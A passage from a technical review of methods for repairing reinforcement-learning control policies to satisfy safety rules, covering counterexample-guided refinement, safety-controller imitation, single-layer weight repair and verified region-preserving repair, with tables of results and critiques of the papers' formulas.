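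Suppose that in some state the sub-policy moves up with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, while the original moves up with probability 0.2 and left with probability 0.8. The ratio is about 0.22 for "up" and 8 for "left". When the program samples "up", the update makes "up" more likely. When it samples "left", the ratio is already above 1.2, so the objective is flat and the sample has no effect. If $p$ is the original policy's probability of moving up, the average objective over the sub-policy's actions is

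$$\min(p,\, 1.08) + \min(1-p,\, 0.12)$$

This rises from 0.32 at $p = 0.2$ to 1 at $p = 0.88$ and stays there. The update therefore stops once the original policy moves left at most 12% of the time.

Without clipping, the average would be $p + (1-p) = 1$ for every $p$, and the update would have no preferred direction. Clipping limits the update in ordinary PPO, but here it causes much of the change in the policy. Discarding actions that lead to violations pushes the policy further towards safe behaviour.

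Ordinary clipping discourages an update from taking the policy far from its predecessor, but the modified ratio measures only the distance to the sub-policy. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta argue that the refined policy stays close to the original because the adjustments are local. The printed formula does not enforce this, so closeness depends on making few updates with data from few states. Fixing the advantage at 1 gives equal weight to every action in a corrected run, so if the sub-policy behaves differently in harmless parts of the run, the original policy learns those differences too.

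A correction can be small. In the supplement's grid example, the update changed eight of a tiny network's 32 connection weights by between 0.04 and 0.06, and the rest by less than 0.002. That network had to handle only a few squares. In a larger network, a small change to the shared weights may alter actions in states far from any failure.

### Correcting the policy instead of overriding it

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta considered letting the sub-policy take over in selected states. One objection is that the original policy would never learn a better way around the danger. They also expected the combined policy to be further from the original and possibly earn less reward. They add that industrial users generally don't welcome disruptive changes to a controller they have already optimised.

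They did not test this alternative, and the argument about distance is open to question. An override that acts only in listed states leaves the policy's choices in all other states unchanged, whereas a gradient update can change choices anywhere. The better argument against overriding is that it needs a reliable rule for when to hand over control. On the walker, a rule that triggered too often would hand control to a sub-policy that fails in most of its directed tests.

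### Results on four control tasks

The main experiments use four tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated environments. Each search used 200 test runs, and the table gives averages over 20 searches of the original policy. The last column comes from the supplement, where the searches were repeated with randomly chosen parameters.

| Task | Specification | Failures, directed search | Failures, random search |
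|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Limits on the cart's position and momentum and on the pole's angle | 174.4 | 123.7 |
| Pendulum | Total reward above −300 | 80.1 | 2 |
| Two-legged walker | Body angle between −0.8 and 2, position above 0 | 40.6 | 35.6 |
| Lunar lander | Land within 0.4 of the centre, limited tilt near the ground, reward above 0 | 40.9 | 1.7 |

The random searches give a better estimate of how common the failures were. About 62% of randomly chosen cart-pole runs failed, compared with 18% for the walker and 1% for the pendulum and the lander. One of the two causes that Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta name is that failures are too rare to affect the average reward. This could explain the pendulum and lander results but not the cart-pole ones. The directed search found 24 to 40 times as many failures as random testing on the pendulum and the lander. On the walker it found only slightly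 more, and the difference was about as large as the variation between searches.

They then compared the refined policy with three others. The first was trained from scratch with a penalty for violations, but without the varied masses, speeds or starting states that the search uses. The second was the sub-policy on its own. The third was trained from scratch with the penalty, using both the original training runs and the failing runs. Each cell gives the number of failures a search found and the number of training steps.

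| Task | Penalty from the start | Sub-policy alone | Retrained with failing runs | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 179; 900,000 | 52; 150,000 | 0; 1 million | 0; 150,000 + 80,000 |
| Pendulum | 89; 1.6 million | 102; 850,000 | 0; 1.8 million | 89; 850,000 + 20,000 |
| Walker | 45; 7.5 million | 145; 2.8 million | 41; 8 million | 0; 2.8 million + 20,000 |
| Lander | 42; 1.1 million | 18; 400,000 | 5; 1.2 million | 0; 400,000 + 20,000 |

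For the refined policy, the first number is the steps used to train the sub-policy, and the second is the steps used to update the original policy. Refinement took about a quarter to a half as many steps as retraining. These totals leave out the steps that trained the original policy. That is fair when such a policy already exists, especially since retraining also uses failing runs from an earlier policy. An engineer starting with nothing would have to add those steps to the total for either method.

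The strongest result for refinement comes from the walker. The refined policy had no failures after 2.82 million steps, while the retrained one still had 41 after 8 million. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta attribute the gap to the way retraining spreads its updates over all the data instead of targeting the failures. The gap is much larger than the variation between searches, which had a standard deviation of about 4. But the comparison doesn't include the variation between repeated training runs, so part of the gap could also be due to an unlucky retraining run.

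The supplement adds three simulated walking robots, for which the search found averages of 22.6, 16.6 and 36.4 failures. It describes these failures as corrected but doesn't report how many failures a new search found after refinement, so these tasks add little evidence that the repairs worked.

### The pendulum entry and the missing returns

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta state in their discussion of the results that a search of 200 runs found no counterexamples in the refined policies, but the pendulum row of their table lists 89. This may be a copying error, because the same row lists 89 for the policy trained with a penalty. It may also be a real failure of the method, since the sub-policy that guided the correction had 102 failures. The 89 appears in the official version of the paper, and neither the supplement nor the conference's page for the paper corrects it.

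A plot of the pendulum policy's actions shows that strong pushes became less common after the update, but it doesn't show whether the failures disappeared. The code is public, so rerunning the experiment could answer that. For now, the published numbers support the claim that refinement removed all detected failures on three of the four tasks.

The evidence about reward is weaker. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta claim that refined policies do not differ significantly from the originals in reward, but their reward plots show the original policy and the sub-policy during training. They give no return for the refined policy. Instead, they measure how far its states differ from those of the original policy:

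$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\sum_t \left|s_{i,t} - s'_{i,t}\right|^2}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ and $s'_{i,t}$ are the states of the original and refined policies at step $t$ of run $i$, and $n$ is 1,000. The average was 1.3 for cart-pole, 2.2 for the lander, 10.9 for the pendulum and 11.2 for the walker.

These distances are hard to interpret because they grow with the length of the run and depend on the units of each state variable, so they can't be compared between tasks. Cart-pole and pendulum runs last up to 200 steps, so for full-length runs the averages correspond to typical differences of about 0.09 and 0.77 per step. Whether 0.77 is small depends on how much two runs of the original policy differ, which the paper does not report. Even a small distance doesn't guarantee a similar return. A lander that comes down just beside the permitted zone follows almost the same path as one that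 lands just inside it, and a crash differs from a soft landing mainly in the last few steps.

The chosen specifications also make refinement unlikely to reduce reward. The pendulum must earn a total reward above −300, the lander above 0 and one of the supplement's walking robots above 500. Any run that breaks one of these rules has a low total reward by definition, so correcting it raises the total. Other rules forbid events that the reward already discourages. In cart-pole, the policy earns a point for every step until the pole tips or the cart leaves the track, and the walker loses 100 points if it falls. The clearest conflict between reward and specification is in the lander task, where some runs earned over 200 points but landed outside the permitted zone.

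In most of the failures, therefore, training did not produce the behaviour that its own reward favoured, at least under the varied conditions of the search. Repairing these failures need not reduce return. The experiments provide much less evidence about specifications that forbid the most rewarding behaviour, where the lower bound on return loss applies in full.

### Failures with no safe route to the goal

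The 2021 method assumes that the sub-policy can find a safe way to complete the task. Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this may be impossible, and distinguish three kinds of failing run:

- The agent could reach its goal safely by another route.
- No safe route leads to the goal, but the agent could stay safe by stopping or waiting.
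- The run starts in a state that already breaks the specification, which they call irrecoverable.

This use of "irrecoverable" is narrower than the usual one. A car that starts too fast and too close to an obstacle to stop has not yet broken the rule, but it has no safe route or safe stopping place, so it fits none of the three descriptions.

One example is a grid with two agents, where reaching the flag earns 10 points, moving loses 1 and waiting loses 2. The agents must not enter a burning square or collide. One agent can avoid the fire by moving up earlier, but the other agent is about to enter the same square. The safe correction is to wait for one step and then move up. From a start lower on the grid, every route to the flag passes through the fire, so the best an agent can do is stop before it.

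With several agents, a correction that satisfies one rule can break another, as in the near collision. The agents also share one network, so correcting one of them changes the behaviour of all of them. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore train the sub-policy with a penalty for breaking any of the rules, and replace the fixed advantage of 1 with an estimate. They update the original policy only when this estimate is positive. It comes from a critic, a network that predicts returns, trained on both the task reward and the penalties. A critic trained on reward alone would give a low estimate to a safe action that reduces the task reward.

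The method first treats every failing run as if a safe route to the goal existed. It then takes the runs that still fail and continues training the updated policy from the state just before the violation. In this second stage, the task reward no longer counts near a violation. Instead, the policy receives a small reward $\delta$ for coming close to a violation without committing one, and a penalty for committing one.

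In the grid example, an agent that continues through the fire earns 7 points from that state onwards. Six waits at −2 points each earn −12, although the paper prints −10. Waiting therefore earns 19 points less than continuing. The second stage still selects waiting because waiting earns a total of $6\delta$ under the new reward.

Rewarding states close to the boundary keeps the corrected run near the original one, but also trains the policy to leave almost no margin for error. The order of the stages adds another risk. If the first stage fails to correct a run because it was poorly trained, the second stage treats the run as having no safe route and may teach the agent to give up a goal it could have reached.

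### How large the violation penalty must be

The extension also sets a condition for the weight of the penalty, which the 2021 paper had simply fixed at 10. At a violating step $t$, the reward becomes

$$r_t + \beta_t\,(\varphi_x - t)$$

where $\varphi_x$ is the sum of the scores for all the rules. The penalty grows with the severity of the violation and with time. Gangopadhyay and colleagues claim that each update makes the policy safer if, at every violating step $h$,

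$$\beta_h > \frac{r_h}{h - \varphi_x}$$

This makes the reward for the violating step itself negative. For example, if a violation at step 4 earns 10 points and $\varphi_x$ is −1, the penalty is $5\beta$, so $\beta$ must be greater than 2.

The condition is too weak to guarantee safety. Take the two-route example again, and suppose that the short route always crosses the forbidden cell. Each move loses 1 point, so $r_h = -1$ and any positive $\beta$ satisfies the condition. With a penalty of only 0.3, the short route earns 5.7 and the long one 2, so a sub-policy that maximises its return would still cross the cell. The proof avoids this problem by treating every step from the state before the violation to the end of the run as a violation, but in the example only one step is a violation.

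Adding the scores can also reward a violation. If one rule has a score of −0.2 and another a score of 3, their sum is 2.8, so a violation at step 1 receives a bonus of $1.8\beta$ instead of a penalty. Using the smallest score would avoid this.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also prove that if the original policy was optimal, a corrected run earns no more reward than the original failing run. This follows from the definition of optimality, and makes the possible loss of reward more explicit than the 2021 paper did.

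### Results with several agents

The experiments use two walkers carrying a package, a line of three cars that coordinate their speeds, and a robotic ant whose legs act as separate agents. The table gives the number of counterexamples at each stage.

| Task | Rule | Before | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers | Each body stays within its angle limit | 133 | 6 | 0 |
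| Walkers | They do not collide | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Walkers | The package stays off the ground | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | Each car keeps to its path | 25 | 0 | not needed |
| Cars | They do not collide | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Cars | They keep moving when the gaps are safe | 21 | 0 | not needed |
| Ant | The legs stay clear of the walls | 115 | 10 | 0 |
| Ant | The body stays balanced | 70 | 22 | 10 |

Of 437 counterexamples, the first stage corrected 392 and the second corrected 35. In the runs that needed the second stage, the walkers learned to stand still and balance the package instead of taking an unsafe step towards the goal. This satisfies the specification, but an operator who needs the package delivered would consider it a failure.

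The paper attributes the ant's ten remaining failures to irrecoverable starts. An engineer can test this, using the paper's definition, by checking whether the first state of each run already breaks the rule. If it does, no policy could pass, and the start should not be in the permitted set. If it doesn't, better training or an earlier correction might prevent the failure.

A new search of the refined walkers found no violations in 200 runs. The extension also did better than the other methods it was compared with. Retraining with a penalty took longest and corrected the smallest share of failures, while the 2021 update rule left some uncorrected. The 2021 rule was tested on agents with a shared network, where forcing every action with an advantage of 1 is especially disruptive, so the result doesn't show that the rule works badly for a single agent. The comparison also isn't independent,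 because the team behind it includes both developers of the original method.

The reward curves are again incomplete. They cover the original policy, the sub-policy and the second stage of training, but rewards from training on failing runs don't show what the final policy earns from ordinary starts. The sub-policies earned no more than the originals.

### A theory of refinement from counterexamples

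None of these experiments shows that the loop must end with a safe policy. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Data-Driven Policy Refinement*, which contains five theorems and no experiments, Baheri (2023) tries to prove that a similar loop does end with one. That loop alternates Bayesian optimisation with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour.

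The central update has its signs reversed. Baheri defines a reward that is high for safe runs and low for unsafe ones, then chooses the parameters that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi]$$

Minimising the first term favours unsafe runs. The second term is $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, so minimising it reduces exploration, although the stated aim is to increase exploration. Maximising the expression instead would fix both errors.

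The first theorem states that the loop converges to a safe policy. Its proof assumes that no update lowers the robustness value, which is the hardest part to establish because correcting one failure can create another. Even with this assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow. A robustness value that rises through −2, −1.5, −1.33 and so on towards −1 converges, but the policy stays unsafe. Baheri then argues that the return must approach that of the best safe policy, but a robot can satisfy every safety rule by standing still and earning nothing.

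The second theorem bounds the final robustness value from below:

$$g(\theta^*) \ge g(\theta_1) - L\,C\,(n-1)$$

Here $g(\theta_1)$ is the initial value, $n$ the number of iterations, $C$ the largest change in the parameters per iteration, and $L$ a limit on how fast $g$ can change with the parameters. The bound gets worse with every iteration. With $L = 2$, $C = 0.1$ and an initial value of −0.5, it guarantees only that $g$ is at least −2.5 after 11 iterations. The assumption that updates never reduce robustness would by itself guarantee at least −0.5.

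The third theorem bounds the gap between a policy's expected reward on the sampled data and in the true environment. Baheri adds up an error for each iteration, so this bound also weakens as the loop continues. The printed total is smaller than the actual sum. For 10 iterations and 95% confidence, the part that depends on the number of samples $N$ should be about $33/\sqrt{N}$, but the formula gives $15/\sqrt{N}$. The theorem also assumes that the samples are independent, but Bayesian optimisation chooses each test based on earlier results.

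The fourth theorem gives the convergence rate only as an unspecified decreasing function, so we can't use it to predict how many rounds a repair will need. According to the fifth, if two models of the environment differ by at most $\varepsilon$, a policy's expected rewards under them also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The two-route example contradicts this under any ordinary measure of the difference between transition probabilities. A simulator with a slip probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 differs from the real floor by 0.009, but with a penalty of 1,000 the short route's expected return changes by 9 points.

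Baheri recommends formally verifying the final policy separately. As the theorems stand, the whole guarantee would have to come from that check.

### Later work

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use parts of the same approach, but they don't rerun the original experiments. *Refinery* (2025) uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the starting positions from which a trained policy gets further practice at simulated robotic assembly. The average success rate rose from 80.53% to 91.51%, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. This supports directing extra training at difficult starts, but *Refinery* measures task success and does not test a safety specification.

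*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) expands a ship controller's training set with scenarios in which the controller fails. It cites the 2021 method as similar, but uses the failures during training instead of correcting a finished policy. Its specifications are written in signal temporal logic and can include rules about timing, which the 2021 method can't handle.

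*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes an existing policy on counterexamples from a verifier instead of a search. The policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple tests on the state. On a task where a car must climb a hill, the method turned an unsafe policy into a safe one in 53 of 60 runs. Because a verifier judges the result, a success is stronger evidence of safety than a search of 200 runs that finds no counterexample. The other seven attempts failed, so even exact counterexamples don't guarantee a successful repair.

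## Repairing a policy while keeping it close to the original

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's update formula has no term that keeps the policy close to the original. Other repair methods make closeness part of the optimisation, but they measure it in different ways. They may limit changes to the policy's actions or to the network's weights, or protect the starting states from which the policy was already safe.

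### Learning from a safety controller

Zhou and colleagues begin with a trained policy that runs alongside a safety controller. Before each action, the controller uses a model of the system to simulate the policy for the next $T$ steps. If the simulated run stays safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the controller looks for any safe sequence of $T$ steps that begins with the proposed action. It replaces the action only if this search fails, using the first step of a safe sequence that begins with a different action. If no safe sequence exists, the model predicts a violation up to $T$ steps in advance.

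This protection takes a lot of computation, so repair aims to make the safety controller's searches rare. In a driving simulation, the policy took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action, while the safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its search problem. The car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds, so an average search lasted as long as 13 actions.

Naive repair runs the policy and the safety controller together, records each state and the action taken, and trains the policy to reproduce those actions, including the controller's corrections. It repeats this, adding new runs to the old ones, until the controller doesn't intervene in a whole batch or the program reaches its limit on rounds. Each batch contained 20 runs in one experiment and 10 in the other. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 14% after 20 runs without an intervention, and 26% after 10.

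### What interventions cost

A policy that copies the safety controller also copies its inefficiency. Zhou and colleagues bound the added cost for a task of $H$ steps, assuming that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that the original policy is optimal. Let $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ be the probabilities that the safety controller intervenes at least once, at least twice and at least three times in a run. The expected cost then rises by at most

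$$\epsilon_1 H + \epsilon_2 (H-1) + \epsilon_3\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

For $H = 100$ and probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, this is 5 + 1.98 + 49.5, or about 56. Almost 90% of the total comes from the last term, although only one run in 100 has three or more interventions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that frequent interventions can make the added cost grow with the square of $H$.

The bound is valid but much looser than it needs to be. In a run without interventions, the policy acts as it would alone, so the cost doesn't change. In any other run, the cost can rise by at most $H$, because only the $H$ states after the start can differ and each has a cost of at most 1. The expected increase is therefore at most $\epsilon_1 H$, which is 5 in the example, and it cannot grow with the square of $H$.

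So the theorem doesn't show that three interventions are worse than one. Repeated interventions can still cause problems in practice, for example when a car drifts to the edge of its lane, the safety controller steers it back, and the policy lets it drift out again.

### Finding the safe run nearest to the original

Minimally deviating repair looks for safe runs that the original policy would most likely have produced. The original policy always takes the same action in the same state, so it would never produce a corrected run exactly. Zhou and colleagues therefore imagine that its actions contain a little random (Gaussian) noise. The most likely safe run is then the one with the smallest sum of squared differences in action,

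$$J = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left\lVert \pi(x_t) - \pi_0(x_t) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi$ the repaired one, and $x_t$ the state at step $t$.

Squaring the differences favours several small corrections over one large one. Suppose a car must reduce its push by a total of 0.4 to arrive safely. Making the whole reduction in one step gives $J = 0.08$, while reducing the push by 0.1 in each of four steps gives 0.02. A safety controller tends to make the large correction, because it intervenes only when the proposed action would leave no safe way to continue.

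The repair has five steps:

1. Use naive repair to obtain a safe policy and a set of safe runs.
2. Find small changes to the states and actions in these runs that reduce $J$ without breaking the safety rule, using a linear approximation of how the system moves.
3. Train the policy on the changed runs.
4. Apply naive repair again, in case the approximation or the training has brought back a violation.
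5. Repeat from step 2 until $J$ stops changing noticeably.

The search in step 2 always has a solution, because it can leave the safe runs unchanged. But the method fails if naive repair can't produce a safe policy in step 1.

### Mountain car

In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine must drive out of a valley to the top of a hill in as few steps as possible. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, then added a rule that the car's speed must not exceed 0.02 at the top. The task's maximum speed is 0.07. Every plotted run of the original policy broke the rule.

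The original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs. After naive repair, the policy took 89.3 steps, 6.6% more than the original. After minimally deviating repair, it took 84.9 steps, only 1.3% more than the original, and the safety controller never had to intervene.

Here the task reward and the specification do conflict, since the car arrives fastest by ignoring the speed limit. A safe policy existed that was only 1.1 steps slower than the original, but naive repair didn't find it. This result covers one trained policy, and Zhou and colleagues report steps instead of return.

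### Driving on ice

The second experiment uses CARLA, a driving simulator. The policy learned by imitating a person who drove on empty roads at 8 metres per second and kept to the middle of the lane. Training involved no reward, so the experiment can't measure return loss, but it shows how each repair changes the driving.

Zhou and colleagues tested the policy in a roundabout with a patch of frictionless ice. The rule required a car that left its lane to return within 5 seconds. Under the original policy, the car skidded out of its lane and stayed out. The safety controller brought the car back, although it used only a simple approximate model of how the car moves.

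| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original, on ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimally deviating repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

Naive repair took 5 rounds to produce a policy that needed no interventions, and minimally deviating repair continued from that policy for 25 rounds. The naively repaired car slowed sharply, much as it did under the safety controller. The car repaired with minimal deviation never went slower than the original had on the ice, and it stayed closest to the middle of the lane.

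Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice and ran both repaired policies again. The naively repaired car steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of its lane, while the car with the minimally deviating repair stayed in its lane. The state contains the car's position, speed and direction but not the road's friction, so a policy can learn where the ice was but cannot tell whether it is still there. Naive repair had introduced an error on a road that the original policy handled well, and a test with the ice in place would not have revealed it. The evidence covers only one roundabout and one patch of ice.

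### Editing the weights of one layer

Training on corrected runs doesn't guarantee that a policy obeys the rule even on the data it trained on. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, instead calculate new weights with the rule as a strict condition. Their method, NNRepLayer, changes the weights of one layer and keeps the others fixed. It solves

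$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_n \lVert y_n - t_n \rVert^2 + \delta$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_n \text{ obeys the rule for every repair sample } n,$$

$$\lvert w_i - w_i^{\text{old}} \rvert \le \delta \text{ for every weight } i \text{ in the layer}$$

Here $y_n$ is the network's output for sample $n$, $t_n$ is the target from the original training data, and $\delta$ is the largest change in any weight. Majd and colleagues include the training error because small changes in weights can cause large changes in output, so a small $\delta$ alone would not preserve the network's performance.

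The network's ReLU units make this problem hard to solve. Let $z$ be the input to a unit, $x$ its output, and $-l$ and $u$ the lowest and highest values that $z$ can take. The program adds a variable $\phi$ that must be 0 or 1, along with four conditions:

$$x \ge 0,\quad x \ge z,\quad x \le u\,\phi,\quad x \le z + l\,(1-\phi)$$

The linear conditions force $x = z$ when $\phi = 1$ and $x = 0$ when $\phi = 0$. The result is a mixed-integer quadratic programme, which has a quadratic objective, linear conditions and some variables that must be whole numbers. Changing only one layer keeps the conditions linear, because the weights of two adjustable layers would multiply each other.

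Each sample needs its own variable $\phi$ for every ReLU unit in the adjusted layer and the layers after it. With 150 samples, adjusting a last hidden layer of 32 units requires 4,800 of these variables.

### The lower-leg prosthesis

Majd and colleagues applied NNRepLayer to the controller of a motorised ankle. The controller is a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, which calculates the ankle angle from motion sensors on the upper and lower leg. It learned from recordings of a healthy person walking, so again there was no reward. They tested three rules in simulation:

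- The ankle angle never exceeds 10 degrees.
- The angle changes by at most a set amount, 1.5 or 2 degrees, from one step to the next. The paper gives this limit in degrees per second, but its formula compares consecutive outputs.
- When the thigh angle is between −2 and −0.5 degrees, the ankle angle stays out of the range from 1 to 3 degrees.

The experiments compared the method with fine-tuning, which continues training on corrected examples, and with retraining from scratch. They used 150 samples for repair and 2,000 for testing. In the table, the first number is the percentage of violations corrected, and the second is the percentage of previously safe test inputs that became unsafe. All figures are averages over 50 repairs.

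| Rule | NNRepLayer | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle limit | 99; 0.09 | 97; 0.95 | 98; 0.65 |
| Limit on change per step | 98; 0.19 | 88; 2.47 | 98; 0.28 |
| Conditional rule | 93; 0.11 | 72; 0.27 | 76; 0.12 |

After repair with NNRepLayer, 1%, 2% and 7% of the violations remained. The remaining violations must involve inputs outside the repair samples, because the programme forces every repair sample to obey the rule. An earlier method, REASSURE, adds patches to the network's output in selected regions. It did almost as well on the angle limit. On the limit on change per step, it corrected only 19% of violations and made 85% of the safe inputs unsafe.

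NNRepLayer's clearest advantage over retraining was on the conditional rule, but it didn't stay closer to the original outputs under any of the three rules. The average difference from those outputs was 1.4 for both methods under the angle limit and 0.5 for both under the limit on change per step. Under the conditional rule, it was 0.35 for NNRepLayer and 0.31 for retraining. A likely reason is that both methods fit the same training data. Retraining was therefore a serious alternative for this small network.

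Majd and colleagues tested the angle limit and the limit on change per step on the real device, but tested the conditional rule only in simulation. One able-bodied person walked on the prosthetic ankle for 10 minutes, using an adapter that attached it to the lower leg. The adapter's weight and position altered the person's stride, so the inputs differed from the training data. The repaired controller kept the angle within the device's limits of −14 to 24 degrees and stayed within the limit on change per step. Majd and colleagues don't report how often the unrepaired controller broke these limits on the device, so the test doesn't show how much the repair helped.

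A much simpler method could enforce all three rules. Each rule restricts a single output for a given input, so a program could replace any forbidden angle with the nearest permitted one. This would work for every input, not just the repair samples. Majd and colleagues don't compare their method with this one.

Rules about an action's effects are harder to enforce this way. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) extends the approach to such rules with a model that predicts the effects of each action. The extended method also allows changes to several layers and to other types of unit.

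### What a guarantee on samples covers

NNRepLayer guarantees that the repaired network obeys the rule on the repair samples. Between two samples with angles of 9.9 degrees, the network's output can still rise above 10 degrees. Majd and colleagues found few violations on test inputs far from the repair samples, but this result covers only one controller.

*Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) adds a verifier to cover the inputs between the repair samples. After each repair, the verifier searches for new violations and adds them to the repair samples. If it finds none, the rule holds for every input in the chosen set, but the loop is not guaranteed to reach this point.

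A test of the angle limit measured the share of samples that had no violation within a given distance. At distance 0.5, the share was 100% after one repair. At distance 1, it was 88% after the second repair and 100% after the third.

Computing time also limits the method. For a network with 256 units per layer and 1,000 samples, Majd and colleagues stopped the solver after 10 hours and used the best solution it had found. Changing only some of a layer's units can be much faster. In a network with 64 units per layer, adjusting 10 well-chosen units took 30 minutes instead of 6 hours and gave an objective value of 42.99, compared with 40.29 for the whole layer. For some random choices of 10 units, the repair problem had no solution.

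### Protecting the starts that were already safe

The objective of NNRepLayer discourages new violations but doesn't forbid them. *Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) corrects the policy at one known counterexample while preserving safety on a separate, verified set of states, but it requires a special kind of network called a two-level lattice. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim, but for ordinary networks and many starting states from which the policy fails. It gives the example of a care robot that fails only when it starts in the kitchen. A repair corrects that failure but makes the robot drive unsafely in the patient's bedroom.

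They divide the starting states into small regions and look for a policy that makes as many failing regions safe as possible, on condition that every region already proved safe remains so. The original policy meets this condition, so the problem always has a solution, although the best one may repair nothing. Their method, incremental simulated annealing repair (ISAR), works as follows:

1. A verifier checks each region under the original policy. The program protects the regions that pass.
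2. The program samples starting states in every region and calculates the robustness value of each run. A region with at least one failing run needs repair.
3. The program picks the failing region with the highest average robustness value, which is probably the easiest to repair, and adds small random changes to all the network's weights.
4. It keeps a change that improves a combined score, and sometimes one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. It rejects any change that makes a protected sample fail.
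5. Once a region has no failing samples, it becomes protected too. When the search ends, the verifier checks all regions again.

The score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{samples under repair}} \rho \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{\text{protected samples}} \log \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the robustness value of the run from each sample, $K$ and $M$ are the numbers of samples in the two groups, and $\lambda$ sets how much protection counts. The logarithm falls steeply as $\rho$ approaches zero, which discourages changes that leave protected runs only just safe. As printed, the probability of keeping a worse change has the wrong sign and would always exceed 1, so anyone implementing the method from the paper would have to correct it.

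Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on two simulated systems. An underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and a mountain car had to reach the hilltop within 110 steps. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' mountain car, this one had no speed limit at the top, so the two mountain car results aren't comparable.

ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the vehicle and 23.5% for the car (23.9% in one passage), without losing any verified regions. Some reinforcement-learning methods repaired almost as many regions for the vehicle but lost verified regions. For the car, one of them repaired 27.3%, more than ISAR, but lost about 89% of the verified regions.

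Lu and colleagues also tested minimally deviating repair and a version of NNRepLayer that changed only the last layer. Neither lost any verified regions for the vehicle, but each lost about 90% of them for the car. The car was a harsh test because both methods learn from corrected runs, and the controller meant to supply them succeeded from only 2 of 8,173 failing starts. This left each method with 220 data points for the car, compared with 14,130 for the vehicle. The result shows how much these methods depend on good corrections, but not how they perform with them.

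Without its safeguards, ISAR lost the proofs for 9 verified regions in the vehicle task and 29 in the car task. It made more of the car's failing regions safe but no more of the vehicle's, so the safeguards limited the repair only for the car, the harder task. They also lengthened the repair from 27 to 1,560 seconds for the vehicle and from 15 to 360 seconds for the car.

The final check showed that the verified regions were preserved, but the search doesn't guarantee this because it only checks samples. If a protected region fails the final check, Lu and colleagues suggest using more samples or a larger $\lambda$. The percentages for repaired regions are weaker evidence, because they include regions that the verifier couldn't prove safe but where all 100 sampled starts succeeded. At 95% confidence, up to about 3% of the starts in such a region could still fail.

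Verification took far longer than repair. It averaged 360 seconds per region for the vehicle's 2,000 regions and 1,975 seconds per region for the car's 900. Each full check therefore takes about 8 days of processor time for the vehicle and 21 days for the car, although regions can be checked in parallel.

### Weights, actions and return

The size of a change to a policy's parameters doesn't determine how much its actions change. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and bias that feed a unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the parameters a lot but leaves every output the same. Conversely, if a policy goes left when a score is positive and right otherwise, a tiny change in one weight can switch its action in a state where the score is 0.001. Lu and colleagues describe minimally deviating repair as limiting the change in the network's parameters, but Zhou and colleagues'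 formula measures the change in actions.

How close a repaired policy's actions are to the original's depends on which states are compared. NNRepLayer compares outputs on recorded inputs, while minimally deviating repair compares actions in states the repaired policy visits. If a repair moves the robot in the two-route example to the long route, the robot visits cells the original policy never reached. The original policy's actions in those cells are untested, so there is little reason to stay close to them.

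Similar actions also don't ensure a similar return, because changing a single choice at the fork can reduce the robot's return by two thirds. If two routes of equal length went round opposite sides of an obstacle, a repair could change almost every action without reducing the return.

Calculating the return loss requires the reward, but Zhou and colleagues designed their method for cases where the original cost function may be unknown. In those cases, similarity in actions is a practical substitute, and it kept the loss of speed small in their mountain car experiment.

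Limiting how many runs the repair changes does limit the return loss. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which the repaired policy ever acts differently from the original. All other runs are identical, so the return loss is at most $q$ times the largest possible difference in return between two runs. If 5% of runs change and returns vary by at most 100 points, the loss is at most 5 points.

Gradient training usually changes almost every action slightly, which puts $q$ near 1 and makes this limit useless. Kresse and colleagues instead patch the policy only in selected cells of the state space. Only runs that enter a patched cell can change, so an engineer can estimate an upper limit on $q$ by running the original policy and measuring the fraction of runs that enter one.

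## Repairs that end in a proof of safety

A repair can end in a proof of safety if a verifier checks the policy after each change, and the repair stops only when the verifier proves that the model contains no violation from any permitted start. A search that finds no more violations doesn't show that the policy is safe, and neither does keeping the repaired policy close to the original. Repair with a verifier takes more computing time than repair with a search, and it may never stop.

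### The repair loop and when it stops

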